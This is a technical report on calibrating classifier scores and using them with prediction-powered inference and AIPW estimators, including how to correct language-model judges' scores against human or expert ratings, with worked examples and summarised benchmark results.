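Recalibration removes the original calibration loss but adds the new map's error, so it lowers the expected Brier score only if the loss is larger than the error. With evenly spread scores, the table of errors above implies that isotonic calibration helps only if the scores are typically wrong by more than about 9 percentage points with 100 labels, 4 with 1,000 or 2 with 10,000. These thresholds are lower when most true probabilities are close to 0 or 1, because the labels are then less noisy.

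The experiments fit this pattern. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neither Platt scaling nor isotonic regression helped neural networks, bagged trees or logistic regression much, even with large calibration sets, and that both did harm with small ones. In Manokhin and Grønhaug's study, CatBoost, TabICL (a neural network pretrained for tabular data) and explainable boosting machines each ranked ahead of their own recalibrated versions on log loss, though the recalibrated versions had less training data. CalArena avoids this problem, and on TabRepo the uncalibrated scores still beat about half of the other methods in a typical comparison.

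An analyst should therefore include "no calibration" among the candidates and compare them on labels that played no part in fitting the maps.

### Choosing a method

With fewer than a few hundred labels, Platt scaling on the log-odds is the safest choice for a model that clearly needs correction. Beta calibration is a good alternative when the two ends of the reliability diagram bend differently. Between several hundred and several thousand labels, Platt scaling, beta calibration or a spline suits a smooth distortion, while isotonic regression suits plateaus or sudden jumps that persist in fresh data. With 10,000 labels or more, the isotonic map's error is usually small, and the main concern is how the map behaves at the lowest and highest scores.

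Predictions of exactly 0 or 1 are a serious problem if the analyst will judge the probabilities by log loss or divide by them. Venn-Abers is then a better choice than plain isotonic regression, and it keeps the flexible shape of the isotonic fit. For decisions that use a threshold well away from 0 and 1, an occasional 0 instead of 0.02, or 1 instead of 0.98, makes no difference.

Benchmark rankings are less useful when the goal is to estimate an average, because they are based on errors in individual predictions. Isotonic regression and binning reproduce the observed rate within every block of the fitting data. A sigmoid fitted to the original 0 and 1 labels matches the overall rate but not the rate in each range of scores. If only the overall mean matters, a straight-line correction may be enough.

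A method that does well on Brier score can still do badly on a particular downstream estimate. In *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) estimated the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve on a task. If a case's true probability is p, the best possible classifier is wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller, so they averaged this smaller value over the calibrated probabilities. They tested the calibration methods on six real datasets by adding known amounts of label noise and checking whether each estimate rose by the right amount.

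On every dataset, isotonic regression ranked between first and fifth of ten methods, and Platt scaling ranked between first and third. Beta calibration was far less reliable, although it was one of the strongest methods in both 2026 benchmarks. On a set of clothing images, its error score was 0.088, versus 0.0024 for isotonic regression. Binning did well with ten bins but usually did much worse with 100.

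## Estimating a rate or mean from few labels and many predictions

Labels are often harder to obtain than predictions. Suppose an analyst has n labelled cases, N unlabelled cases, and a score s for every case from a classifier trained on other data. N is usually much larger than n. The aim is to estimate the population mean of the label Y, which is a rate when every label is 0 or 1.

The mean of the n labels is unbiased but imprecise. Its variance is Var(Y)/n, so with 100 labels and a rate near one half, the standard error is 5 percentage points. The plug-in estimate has very little sampling error but keeps any average error in the scores. Van der Laan and van der Laan compared the two on 1,596 parcels of land in the Amazon, using satellite-based predictions of deforestation. The plug-in estimate was 7.3 percentage points too low, and its confidence interval missed the true rate in all 500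 random splits of the data. The mean of 50 labels, used without predictions, had a typical error of 4.9 points.

### Correcting the average with observed errors

The labelled cases also have scores, so they reveal how far the scores are off on average. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, used this to correct the plug-in estimate. Their method, PPI for short, estimates the mean of Y by

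(mean of s over the N unlabelled cases) + (mean of Y − s over the n labelled cases).

Survey statisticians had used the same formula since the 1970s and called it the "difference estimator". Augmented inverse probability weighting (AIPW), which Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao introduced in 1994 for data with missing values, differs only in the first term, where it averages s over all n + N cases. The correction can also be written as an average over all n + N cases. If r = n/(n + N) is the share of cases with labels, each labelled case represents 1/r cases, so its error gets a weight of 1/r. The method is named after these weights.

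For example, suppose 1,700 cases have a mean score of 0.35. Among the 100 with labels, the mean score is 0.36, but only 21 are positive. Those scores are 0.15 too high on average, so the AIPW estimate is 0.35 − 0.15 = 0.20.

For any fixed score, the expected value of either estimate is E[s] + E[Y] − E[s] = E[Y]. The score cancels, so even random numbers would give an unbiased estimate. Calibration can make the estimate more precise, but it isn't needed to remove bias.

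The cancellation requires that the labelled cases be a random sample of the population and that the score not depend on their labels. If doctors order a test mainly for patients who look ill, the errors among tested patients may differ from those among everyone else, which would make the correction wrong. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to reweight the labelled cases when the two groups differ in a known way, such as the proportion of women.

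"Prediction-Powered Inference" tested PPI on real data by counting the labels needed to reject a false hypothesis. Showing that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms took 189 labels with PPI and 449 without predictions. Showing that there had been some deforestation took 21 labels instead of 35. Across six problems, PPI reduced the number of labels needed by about 15% to 60%.

### How the score affects precision

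Let q be any fixed prediction, either the raw score or a corrected one. The AIPW estimate is the mean of Y − (1 − r)q over the labelled cases, plus (1 − r) times the mean of q over the unlabelled cases. The two samples are independent, so their variances add. After expanding the squares, the variance of the estimate is V(q)/n, where

V(q) = r Var(Y) + (1 − r) Var(Y − q).

With labels alone, V is simply Var(Y). Predictions help if the residual Y − q varies less than Y does.

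Adding a constant to q leaves V(q) unchanged, because the correction removes the constant. The residual variance is the Brier score minus the square of the average error. A classifier whose scores are all 0.2 too high is therefore as useful as a calibrated one, although its plug-in estimate would be 0.2 too high. Errors in the spread of the scores, however, do affect V(q).

The 200-case example from the start of the report shows the size of this effect. Half the cases score 0.8 and half score 0.2, the scores are calibrated, and Var(Y) = 0.25. Let N = 16n, so that r = 1/17. The table compares these scores with the halved version and with a version whose scores are 2.5 times as far from 0.5. The last version has scores of 1.25 and −0.25, which can't be probabilities but could come from a model that rates cases on an unbounded scale.

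| Prediction | Residual variance | V | Standard error with 100 labels | Labels needed to match it without predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 5.0 points | 100 |
| Calibrated, 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.165 | 4.1 points | 151 |
| Halved, 0.4 and 0.1 | 0.1825 | 0.186 | 4.3 points | 134 |
| Spread 2.5 times too widely | 0.3625 | 0.356 | 6.0 points | 70 |

Using the calibrated scores cuts the variance by a third. The over-spread scores contain the same information about each case, but using them gives a higher variance than using no scores at all.

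There is a simple rule behind these numbers. If q is calibrated, its covariance with Y equals its own variance. Multiplying q by a factor c therefore gives

Var(Y − cq) = Var(Y) − (2c − c²) Var(q).

The gain is largest at c = 1 and disappears at c = 2. Scores spread more than twice too widely do harm.

At c = 1, the share of labels saved is (1 − r) Var(q)/Var(Y), or 34% in the example. When unlabelled cases are plentiful, this share is close to R², the share of the variation in Y that the predictions explain. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) recommends R² as a rule of thumb for planning a study. Its more exact formulas matched simulations well except when there were fewer than 20 labels.

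The rule also shows a weakness of PPI. Because PPI averages scores only over the unlabelled cases, it is equivalent to AIPW with every score multiplied by 1 + n/N. With N = 16n this hardly matters: V is 0.166 for PPI and 0.165 for AIPW. But with N = n the factor is 2, and PPI gains nothing from perfectly calibrated scores. Its V stays at 0.25, while AIPW lowers V to 0.205.

*PPI++* (2023) addresses the spread by multiplying every score by a tuning parameter λ. Setting λ = 0 ignores the predictions, and λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI. In the AIPW version, the best λ is Cov(Y, s)/Var(s), the slope from a least-squares regression of the labels on the scores. For the over-spread scores, this slope is 0.4, which exactly cancels the factor of 2.5.

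### Calibrating first, then averaging

A single multiplier cannot correct a curved distortion. Van der Laan and van der Laan propose fitting a calibration map first. Their isotonic version works as follows:

1. Fit an isotonic map to the scores and labels of the n labelled cases with PAV.
2. Apply the map to all n + N scores.
3. Average the n + N corrected values.
4. Compute the squared standard error as Var(Y − (1 − r)q)/n + (1 − r)² Var(q)/N, where q is the corrected value. Estimate the first variance from the labelled cases and the second from the unlabelled ones.
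5. Take 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average as the 95% confidence interval.

The plug-in estimate in step 3 is already an AIPW estimate, even though it includes no explicit correction for observed errors. An isotonic fit has the same mean as its labels, so the average residual on the labelled cases is exactly zero, and adding the AIPW correction would not change the estimate.

Suppose the ten-case example, whose fitted values were 0, 1/3, 1/2 and 1, also has 160 unlabelled cases, with 48 on the lowest step, 48 on the next, 32 on the third and 32 on the highest. Their corrected values add up to 64. The ten labelled cases include five positives, so the estimate is (64 + 5)/170, or 0.41. This is lower than the labelled mean of 0.50 because the highest step holds 30% of the labelled cases but 20% of the unlabelled ones. In effect, the method measures the positive rate on each step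 and weights it by that step's share of all cases, which survey statisticians call post-stratification.

### What the theorem guarantees

Van der Laan and van der Laan prove that, in large samples, no AIPW estimate based on a non-decreasing transformation of the score has lower variance than the isotonic one. These transformations include leaving the score unchanged and multiplying it by a positive number, so the isotonic estimate is at least as precise as AIPW, PPI, and PPI++ with a positive λ. They also include replacing the score with a constant, which is equivalent to using labels alone, so the isotonic estimate is at least as precise as that too. If the actual share of positives never falls as the score rises, no transformation of the score gives lower variance.

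The result assumes that the classifier was trained on other data, that the labelled and unlabelled cases are independent random samples from one population, and that the unlabelled share does not approach zero. It also assumes a limit on extreme outcomes, which labels of 0 and 1 always satisfy.

The guarantee covers only what an analyst can do with the score. For a calibrated score, the residual variance is the average of p(1 − p), which no prediction can remove, plus the grouping loss. If the true probabilities in the running example are 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, as assumed earlier, a perfect classifier would lower the residual variance only from 0.16 to 0.15. A better classifier could lower it much more if the score had a large grouping loss.

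The theorem's large-sample condition is also demanding. With n labels, the error from estimating the map shrinks like n^(−2/3) and the ordinary sampling error like n^(−1/2), so their ratio shrinks like n^(−1/6). Up to a constant, that ratio falls only from 0.46 at 100 labels to 0.32 at 1,000. The theorem is therefore of little use for predicting which method does better with 50 or 100 labels.

### Results on simulated and real data

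In one set of simulations, Van der Laan and van der Laan distorted a good score without changing the order of the cases, apart from some ties. With 400 labels and 6,400 unlabelled cases, the root mean squared error was 0.0175 for AIPW with the raw score and 0.0172 for PPI. With linear, isotonic or smooth monotone calibration, the error was between 0.0164 and 0.0166. Labels alone would have given 0.025, so most of the improvement came from using the score at all, and calibration reduced the error by about another 5%.

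They also used three real datasets that Angelopoulos and colleagues had assembled, covering incomes in the US census, deforestation in the Amazon and spiral galaxies. Every case had a label, so they could hide most of the labels and compare each estimate with the full average. The table shows how many labels used without predictions would give the same precision as one label used with predictions. The figures come from their results for the largest labelled samples, over 500 random splits.

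| Data | Labels | PPI | AIPW | Linear calibration | Isotonic calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 1,000 | 1.53 | 1.53 | 1.61 | 1.62 |
| Deforestation | 500 | 1.14 | 1.33 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
| Spiral galaxies | 1,000 | 2.80 | 2.76 | 2.75 | 2.66 |

Calibration helped modestly with the census data and not at all with the galaxies, whose raw scores needed little correction. The largest gap in the table is between PPI and AIPW on the deforestation data, which had only about two unlabelled cases for each labelled one. With 50 labels, isotonic calibration did no better than PPI on the census data and had about 10% higher variance on the galaxies.

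PPI++ did slightly worse than it should have, because the standard software limits λ to between 0 and 1. Removing the limit lowered the error in 29 of 30 combinations of dataset and sample size and made the results nearly identical to those of linear calibration. This agrees with another of the paper's theorems, that linear calibration and PPI++ without the limit are equivalent in large samples.

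Calibration made far more difference on PPE, a benchmark for models that score language models' answers. One task was to estimate how often people preferred each language model's answer to a competitor's, and a second was about which of two answers is correct. The next table gives the mean squared error for both tasks with 100 labels, averaged over the scoring models.

| Method | Human preference | Correctness |
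|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0.00143 | 0.00201 |
| PPI, raw scores | 0.495 | 0.534 |
| AIPW, raw scores | 0.440 | 0.353 |
| Linear calibration | 0.00139 | 0.00181 |

A mean squared error of 0.495 means a typical error of 0.70 in a quantity that lies between 0 and 1. With 100 labels, it also implies a residual variance of about 50, which is possible only if some scores are on a different scale from the labels. The estimates were still unbiased, and about 90% of the nominal 90% intervals contained the true value, but the intervals were too wide to be useful.

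A few scoring models, notably Skywork and Athene, caused most of the added error. With another, ArmoRM, the main methods had similar errors. Averaging the ratio of errors instead of the errors themselves gives less weight to the worst cases. By that measure, the estimate from labels alone had about 30% of PPI's error on the human-preference task.

Linear calibration removed the damage but improved only a little on labels alone. Its error was 2 to 3% lower for human preference and about 10% lower for correctness, with either 100 or 400 labels. These scores explained only a small part of the variation in the labels. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) likewise found that predictions from language-model judges only slightly reduced the number of labels needed to estimate workers' ratings.

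### Whether the map needs held-out labels

The calibrated estimate uses each label twice, once to fit the map and once to estimate the mean. The AIPW correction normally removes any average error in the predictions, but an isotonic fit forces the residuals to average zero on the labelled cases, whether or not they would on new ones. The correction can then no longer detect an error in the map. In expectation, the resulting bias is

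(1 − r) × (mean of the map over the population − mean of the map over the labelled cases).

The expected difference is zero for a map chosen in advance, but it can be nonzero for a map fitted to the labelled cases. This bias disappears as n grows, and the theorem holds without splitting the data.

A more serious problem in small samples is that the residuals are too small. The interval's width depends mainly on their variance, and PAV fits the map to make them as small as possible. In the ten-case example, their mean square is 0.117. If each case's residual is instead computed from a map fitted without that case, the mean square rises to 0.315, which is larger than the 0.25 variance of the labels. For instance, without the positive case at 0.30, the map's value at that score drops from 1/3 to 0, so the residual grows from 2/3 to 1. With so few labels, the map does not help at all, but the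 interval formula would show a large gain in precision.

Leave-one-out calibration builds this refitting into the estimate. For each labelled case i, the analyst fits a map q₋ᵢ to the other n − 1 labelled cases, and then computes

Yᵢ + (1 − r) × (mean of q₋ᵢ over the unlabelled cases − q₋ᵢ for case i).

The final estimate is the average of these n values. The map q₋ᵢ is fitted without case i or the unlabelled cases, so the two terms in brackets have the same expected value and the estimate is exactly unbiased. The held-out residuals don't average to zero, so the formula has to keep the correction. K-fold cross-fitting works the same way but leaves out a whole fold at a time. Fitting one map to pooled out-of-fold scores would not make the estimate exactly unbiased.

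Van der Laan and van der Laan tested leave-one-out calibration in 14 simulated settings, with 20 to 1,200 labels and either mild or strong distortion of the score. With 20 labels, the intervals from ordinary isotonic calibration contained the true value only 81 to 87% of the time, instead of the nominal 95%. Leave-one-out calibration raised this to between 91 and 93%, but the intervals were wider, and the typical error of the estimate was larger in 13 of the 14 settings. For linear calibration, leaving cases out reduced the error by at most 2%.

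If bias had been the main problem, removing it should have reduced the error. The results instead point to intervals that are too short around estimates that are reasonably good. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) supports this reading with a simulation in which the prediction model itself was trained on the 200 labelled cases:

| Method | Typical error | Interval length | Coverage of 95% intervals |
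|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0.296 | 1.151 | 94.9% |
| Labels reused | 0.141 | 0.427 | 87.1% |
| Labels reused, interval lengthened | 0.141 | 0.533 | 94.2% |
| Cross-fitting | 0.149 | 0.562 | 94.0% |

The bias was negligible in every row. Reusing the labels gave the most accurate estimate, and using a more realistic variance was enough to correct its interval. With 400 labels, reusing them already gave 93.6% coverage.

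This tolerance for reuse depends on how flexible the fitted model is. Reuse completely ruined the estimate in the nearest-neighbour test by Chen and colleagues, so an analyst without a classifier trained on other data needs to hold labels out when training one. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) does this with cross-fitting, so every label still contributes to both the classifier and the estimate. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) likewise uses out-of-fold predictions for the labelled cases and cross-fitted ones for the rest.

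If only the calibration map is fitted to the labels, it is reasonable to reuse them for the estimate when there are several hundred or more. With only a few dozen, leave-one-out calibration gives more reliable intervals, though a simpler map may work better.

### When a straight line is enough

Linear calibration fits q = a + bs by least squares. Its fitted values have the same mean as the labels, so its plug-in estimate is also an AIPW estimate. It did about as well as isotonic calibration in most of the experiments above, and slightly better on PPE.

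The variance formula shows why a more flexible map often gains little once the spread of the scores is right. Suppose the best straight line misses the true map by a typical 5 percentage points. This adds 0.0025 to the residual variance, which raises a value of 0.16 by less than 2%. A typical miss of 10 points raises it by about 6%. An isotonic map avoids this error but adds estimation error, which was about 0.009 with 100 labels in the earlier calculation.

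With very few labels, even the slope can be hard to estimate. In *Regression for the Mean*, Eyre and Madras (2024) estimated how often various language models refuse a request, using small labelled samples and 1,000 unlabelled answers. For some models PPI++ cut the error by about 30% compared with using labels alone, but for others it increased the error by up to 20%. PPI++ did badly when the predictions varied little, because the slope λ is a covariance divided by the variance of the predictions, and a small denominator magnifies any error in the covariance.

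Their remedy is to add a positive constant, chosen by cross-validation, to the denominator of the formula for λ, which pulls λ toward zero. They also tried a sigmoid map with a similar penalty. In the cases where PPI++ had done worst, both methods had about 10% less error than labels alone. The improvement over labels alone was greatest at around 20 labels, and with more labels the first method became almost identical to PPI++.

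The same kind of failure can be much worse with a flexible map. Van der Laan and van der Laan also tested a neural network as the calibration map, followed by a tuned multiplier. With 50 labels or more, its typical error was about 60% of that from labels alone. With 20 labels and a strongly distorted score, it was almost ten times as large. In the worst sample, the network's output was nearly constant, with a variance of about one ten-millionth, and the multiplier was 1,238.

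An analyst can also use the data to choose the calibration map. Van der Laan and van der Laan's automatic version estimates V on held-out labels for the raw score and for linear, smooth monotone and isotonic calibration, then uses the option with the lowest estimate. It performed about as well as the best single method on the three real datasets, and the analyst didn't need to know in advance whether the distortion was linear or curved.

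## Correcting the scores of language-model judges

Developers often use a language model as a judge to score another AI system's answers, because it can grade thousands of answers for the price of a few human ratings. People rate a small sample of the same answers, and an analyst fits a calibration map from the judge's scores to the human ratings. The analyst then uses the corrected scores in place of the missing human ratings. Here Y is often a rating on a scale, such as 1 to 9, instead of a label of 0 or 1. Isotonic regression works the same way, except that the value of each block is a mean rating.

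Suppose a worker rates five answers 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, where 7 or more means usable without edits. A judge scores the same answers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The judge ranks the answers in the same order as the worker, but three answers are usable according to the worker's ratings and none are according to the judge's scores. The example comes from *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, a 2026 audit in which Harry Lyu and Neil Thompson looked for this problem in real judges.

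### Good order, wrong level

Lyu and Thompson built a test suite, O\*NET-Bench, from 45,796 existing ratings of AI answers to workplace tasks. Each answer had one rater, a US worker who reported experience in the relevant occupation. Raters scored answers from 1 to 9 for how a manager would view them, and a score of 7 or higher meant the work needed no edits. Lyu and Thompson compared 33 judge configurations, which combined models from six families with different prompts and settings, on 4,501 test ratings.

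The first test measured how often each judge correctly ordered two answers to the same task that had different human ratings, counting a tie as half. All 33 configurations beat the 50% expected from guessing. The median was 63.1% and the best was 65.8%. A simple statistical model that used only the words in each answer reached 64.3% after training on 36,649 ratings, so most judges' scores carried little more information about the human ratings than the answers' vocabulary did.

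Score levels varied far more. Workers rated 61.1% of the answers 7 or higher, while the percentage that a judge rated 7 or higher ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%, depending on the judge.

| Judge | Pairs in the right order | Mean error, in rating points | Share of answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.5% | −3.23 | 3.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on worker ratings, one answer at a time | 59.6% | +1.21 | about 90% |
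| The same model, all answers to a task together, with examples | 65.8% | −0.65 | 51.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 54.5% | +0.12 | 78.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.7% | +0.91 | 97.9% |
| Workers | | 0 | 61.1% |

Claude Opus and the first Qwen judge ranked answers equally well, but their mean scores were 4.4 points apart. GPT-OSS had almost the right mean, but its scores bunched around the cut-off, so the share of answers it accepted was 17 percentage points too high. Llama gave nearly every answer an 8. Such errors change a study's conclusions. Workers accepted most of the sampled answers in 68.7% of occupations, while Claude Opus accepted most of them in 0.3%.

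The same problem appears in medicine. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, compares judges with physicians on 6,853 decisions about whether an answer met a criterion. Physicians marked 77% as met. GPT-5 marked nearly 19 percentage points fewer as met, and the largest open models marked more than 77%. A judge that marked every criterion as met would agree with the physicians 77% of the time without distinguishing met criteria from unmet ones.

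Developers who choose a judge by its ranking accuracy can therefore end up with a poor measure of quality. Lyu and Thompson repeatedly chose a judge on half of the tasks and tested it on the other half. The mean error in the acceptance share was 10.5 points when they chose by ranking accuracy and 5.8 points when they chose by the acceptance share, which lowered ranking accuracy by less than 2 points.

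A judge can get better at ranking answers within a task while getting worse at comparing tasks. When the trained Qwen model graded all the answers to a task together, it ranked them better, but the correlation between its mean score for each task and the workers' mean fell from 0.215 to 0.096. The correlation also fell on a separate set of tasks and workers. The model was probably scoring answers relative to one another, so it could give a 7 to the best answer to one task and to a middling answer to another. No function of the score alone can correct this, because it must give both answers the same value.

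### What calibration added

Lyu and Thompson next fitted isotonic maps with five-fold cross-validation, keeping all answers to the same task in one fold. For every judge that had scored nearly all the answers, the mean error fell to 0.003 points or less. But the corrected scores explained at most 8.5% of the variance in the ratings. The ratings had a standard deviation of 1.94 points, and the best judge's residuals had a standard deviation of 1.85. Some of the remaining variance is disagreement among workers, which no judge could predict, so the judges may agree better with the average opinion of many workers than the 8.5% suggests.

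A small mean error doesn't show that a judge is informative. Lyu and Thompson also gave every answer the mean rating from the other folds, without using a judge, and estimated the mean just as accurately.

The map must also be fitted to the quantity being estimated. A map fitted to ratings predicts an answer's mean rating, and an answer with a predicted mean of 6.8 may well have a better than even chance of being rated 7 or higher. Counting only the answers with corrected scores of at least 7 treats that answer as a certain rejection. For the median judge, this count missed the true acceptance share by 10.7 points. The error fell to at most 0.1 points when each rating was recoded as 1 if it was at least 7 and 0 otherwise, the map was fitted to those labels, and the resulting probabilities were averaged.

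Finally, Lyu and Thompson tested whether the judges' scores could make estimates from a small set of ratings more precise. They hid the ratings for 50 to 95% of the tasks and estimated the overall mean with a cross-fitted version of prediction-powered inference, which uses observed errors to correct the estimate, as described in the previous section. They computed each residual from an isotonic map fitted to the other folds, because fitting and checking the map on the same ratings would have made the correction zero and exaggerated the gain in precision.

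With that precaution, the gain disappeared. The estimates varied about as much as those from the ratings alone, and the confidence intervals were 2 to 12% wider, partly because they included a rough allowance for uncertainty in the map. Using raw scores with a tuned multiplier changed the standard deviation of the estimates by −4% to +2%. In theory, if predictions explain 8.5% of the variance, a linear correction can reduce the standard deviation by at most 1 − √(1 − 0.085), or 4.3%.

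### A limit on the labels a judge can save

Better judges would save more labels, but the savings are limited when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades. Lyu and Thompson report a 2025 proof by Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt that such a judge cannot cut the number of labels needed by more than half.

An example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge is right about 90 of those 100 answers. The judge is most useful if it flags all 10 wrong answers and its 10 mistakes are all correct answers that it flags. Half of the 20 flagged answers are then correct, as are all 80 of the others, so a calibrated map would give the two groups 0.5 and 1. These values have a variance of 0.04, and correctness has a variance of 0.09, so the judge explains 44% of the variance. By the R² rule of thumb, it saves at most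 44% of the labels. This share approaches 50%, without reaching it, as the model and the judge both approach perfection.

The limit matters most for the newest models, because developers may have no stronger model to use as a judge.

### Adding answer length, and an honest interval

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, had more success with a different task, ranking whole systems. They compared five systems, each a language model with particular instructions, on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. GPT-4.1-nano judged all the answers, and GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, provided the labels. Because the labels came from a model instead of people, the experiment tests the statistical method and not how well either model agrees with people.

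Their calibration map has two stages:

1. Fit a smooth function that predicts the label from the judge's score and the length of the answer.
2. Rank the answers by this prediction, and fit an isotonic map from rank to label.

Using answer length as an input helps because judges often favour long answers regardless of quality. Suppose that among answers with a score of 0.7, the average label is 0.75 for short ones and 0.60 for long ones. A map that uses only the score must give both groups the same value. The two-stage map can give them different values, and its isotonic step still makes the mean prediction equal the mean label on the fitting data.

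Averaged over many sample sizes and label budgets, the raw scores put 90.9% of the pairs of systems in the right order, compared with 91.8% for an isotonic map of the score alone and 94.4% for the two-stage map. A monotone map can change the ranking of systems because it can reverse the order of their mean scores, even though it never reverses the order of two individual answers. Suppose system A's answers all score 0.5, while half of system B's score 0.2 and half score 0.9. B has the higher mean, 0.55. If the map changes 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 to 0, 0.6 and 0.8, A's mean becomes 0.6 and B's becomes 0.4.

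Calibration also reduced the typical error in a system's estimated mean quality from 0.083 to 0.022, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding length as a variable raised the error slightly, to 0.026, so it improved the ranking of the systems but not the estimates of their mean quality.

Landesberg and Narayan estimate a system's mean with a form of AIPW, taking each residual from a map fitted without that prompt's fold. The interval around this estimate has to allow for two kinds of uncertainty, one from the sample of prompts and one from the map itself. With 1,000 prompts and only 50 labels, the map contributed about 90% of the total variance. They compared several ways of computing 95% intervals:

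| Method | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | 0% |
| Calibrated scores, with the map treated as exact | 15–52% |
| Calibrated scores, with a jackknife | 70–89% |
| Residual correction, with a bootstrap | 93–99% |

The jackknife leaves out one fold of labels at a time, refits the map and measures how much the estimate changes. The bootstrap resamples the prompts with replacement 2,000 times, refitting the map and recomputing the estimate each time. This takes little compute because isotonic regression is fast. The raw scores failed completely because their intervals were narrow and centred on the wrong value.

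With about 250 labels, the method ordered 99% of pairs correctly at a fourteenth of the cost of having GPT-5 label everything. This is consistent with the limit of one half, which applies to estimates of equal precision, because ranking five rather different systems takes far less precision than 25,000 labels provide.

### A jury of models and a panel of doctors

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) calibrated language-model judges against human experts. Ten language models diagnosed patients from a large public hospital in South Africa. For each of 300 cases, a pair of specialists agreed on a reference diagnosis and rated one randomly chosen model's diagnosis from 1 to 5. Rating every diagnosis on all four criteria would have taken more than 10,000 evaluations, so a jury of three language models did it instead.

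The jury was about one point stricter than the specialists. Bassett and colleagues fitted a separate isotonic map for each juror and each criterion, using the 300 expert ratings of model diagnoses and 30 of ward doctors' diagnoses. They tested the maps with five-fold cross-validation, then refitted them to all 330 ratings for the final results.

Calibration removed the one-point offset and narrowed the differences between systems. The gap between the best and worst results shrank from 29% to 13%, though that range appears to include the ward doctors, who scored lowest. Among the ten models alone, mean scores ranged from 2.87 to 3.35 before calibration and from 3.76 to 4.01 after. The gap fell by about half, and the order hardly changed.

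Bassett and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the top of the scale, since the maps raised all the scores but could not raise any above 5. Noise in the scores is another likely cause, and it can make the calibrated gaps between systems too small. Suppose two systems' true mean ratings are 3.5 and 4.5, and the judge's mean scores are also a point apart. If scores for individual answers are noisy, experts may rate an answer only half a point higher on average when the judge scores it one point higher. The map then halves every difference, including the one between the systems' mean scores, where the noise has already averaged out, so the systems come out at 3.75 and 4.25. The 300 expert ratings covered 23 models, and about 13 ratings per model is too few to check for this error.

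Narrowing also affects counts of extreme cases. Before calibration, 10 to 18% of each model's diagnoses scored below the threshold for a severe safety risk, and afterwards no more than 2% did for any model. Part of the drop came from a more lenient threshold, but a calibration map that predicts average ratings will also rarely return a very low one. As with the acceptance shares in O\*NET-Bench, an analyst who wants the rate of severe-risk diagnoses should calibrate the probability of severe risk directly.

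Quantile matching keeps the spread by replacing each judge score with the human rating at the same percentile, so the corrected scores have roughly the same distribution as the ratings. *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared 17 calibration methods on five datasets with four judges, and a version of quantile matching had the best overall rank. Fourteen of the 17 methods significantly reduced the error, but the median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.494 both before and after calibration. However, quantile matching does not produce calibrated scores in the sense of E[Y | s] = s. If the judge's scores were random, quantile matching would still spread them across the whole scale, while isotonic regression would return something close to the mean rating for every answer.

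### When the map meets new data

A map fitted to one set of answers can be wrong for another, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose a judge passes 80% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. If half the answers are good, then 80% of the passed answers and 20% of the failed ones are good, so the map assigns them 0.8 and 0.2. In a second set, where only 30% of the answers are good, the judge passes 38%, and the map's average is 0.38 × 0.8 + 0.62 × 0.2, or about 43% instead of 30%.

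Landesberg and Narayan produced this error on purpose with pairs of chatbot answers, of which about 51% were positive. Fitting the map to a sample with 30% positives made the estimate 0.14 too low, and fitting it to one with 70% made it 0.14 too high. An older correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests, avoids the problem by using the pass rates among good and bad answers. In the example, it gives (0.38 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20) = 0.30, the true share. In Landesberg and Narayan's experiment, the older correction's bias stayed below 0.007. But when the two samples had the same mix, its typical error was 0.032, against 0.009 for calibration.

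A change of subject can also alter the judge's behaviour. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) covers eight domains, including mathematics, coding, summarisation and reading comprehension, with 40 questions in each. Two small language models answered the questions, and 13 judges gave the probability that each answer was correct. Automated checks, such as running the code, supplied the labels. Afrin and Shihab fitted each map to 24 labels from one domain and tested it on 24 answers from another, in 1,176 combinations of judge, answering model and pair of domains. The table covers the main set of 448, in which the raw probabilities had a mean Brier score of 0.414.

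| Map | Labels used to fit it | Change in Brier score | Transfers that made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotonic | 24 from another domain | −0.078 | 33% |
| Platt | 24 from another domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature | 24 from another domain | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature | Pooled from the seven other domains | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature | 16 from the same domain | −0.171 | 9% |

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a single number, so it can correct general overconfidence but little else. That made it the safest map to transfer between domains, though 16 labels from the target domain worked better still. The isotonic result reflects both the change of domain and the small sample, since 24 labels are too few for isotonic regression even within one domain. Platt scaling has only two parameters and did no better, which suggests that the change of domain caused much of the harm.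 Transfer was riskier for judges with better raw probabilities. For four larger models, a Platt map from another domain worsened the Brier score in 55% of transfers.

The difference in accuracy between the two domains did not reliably predict these failures. In the main set, its correlation with the change in the Brier score under Platt scaling was 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero. For the second answering model, the correlation was 0.09. Afrin and Shihab also give a counterexample in which half of the answers score 0.25 and half score 0.75. The scores are calibrated in the first domain, but the rates are reversed in the second, so 75% of the low-scoring answers are correct and 25% of the high-scoring ones. Accuracy is 50% in both domains, but every score in the second differs from the actual rate of correct answers by 0.5.

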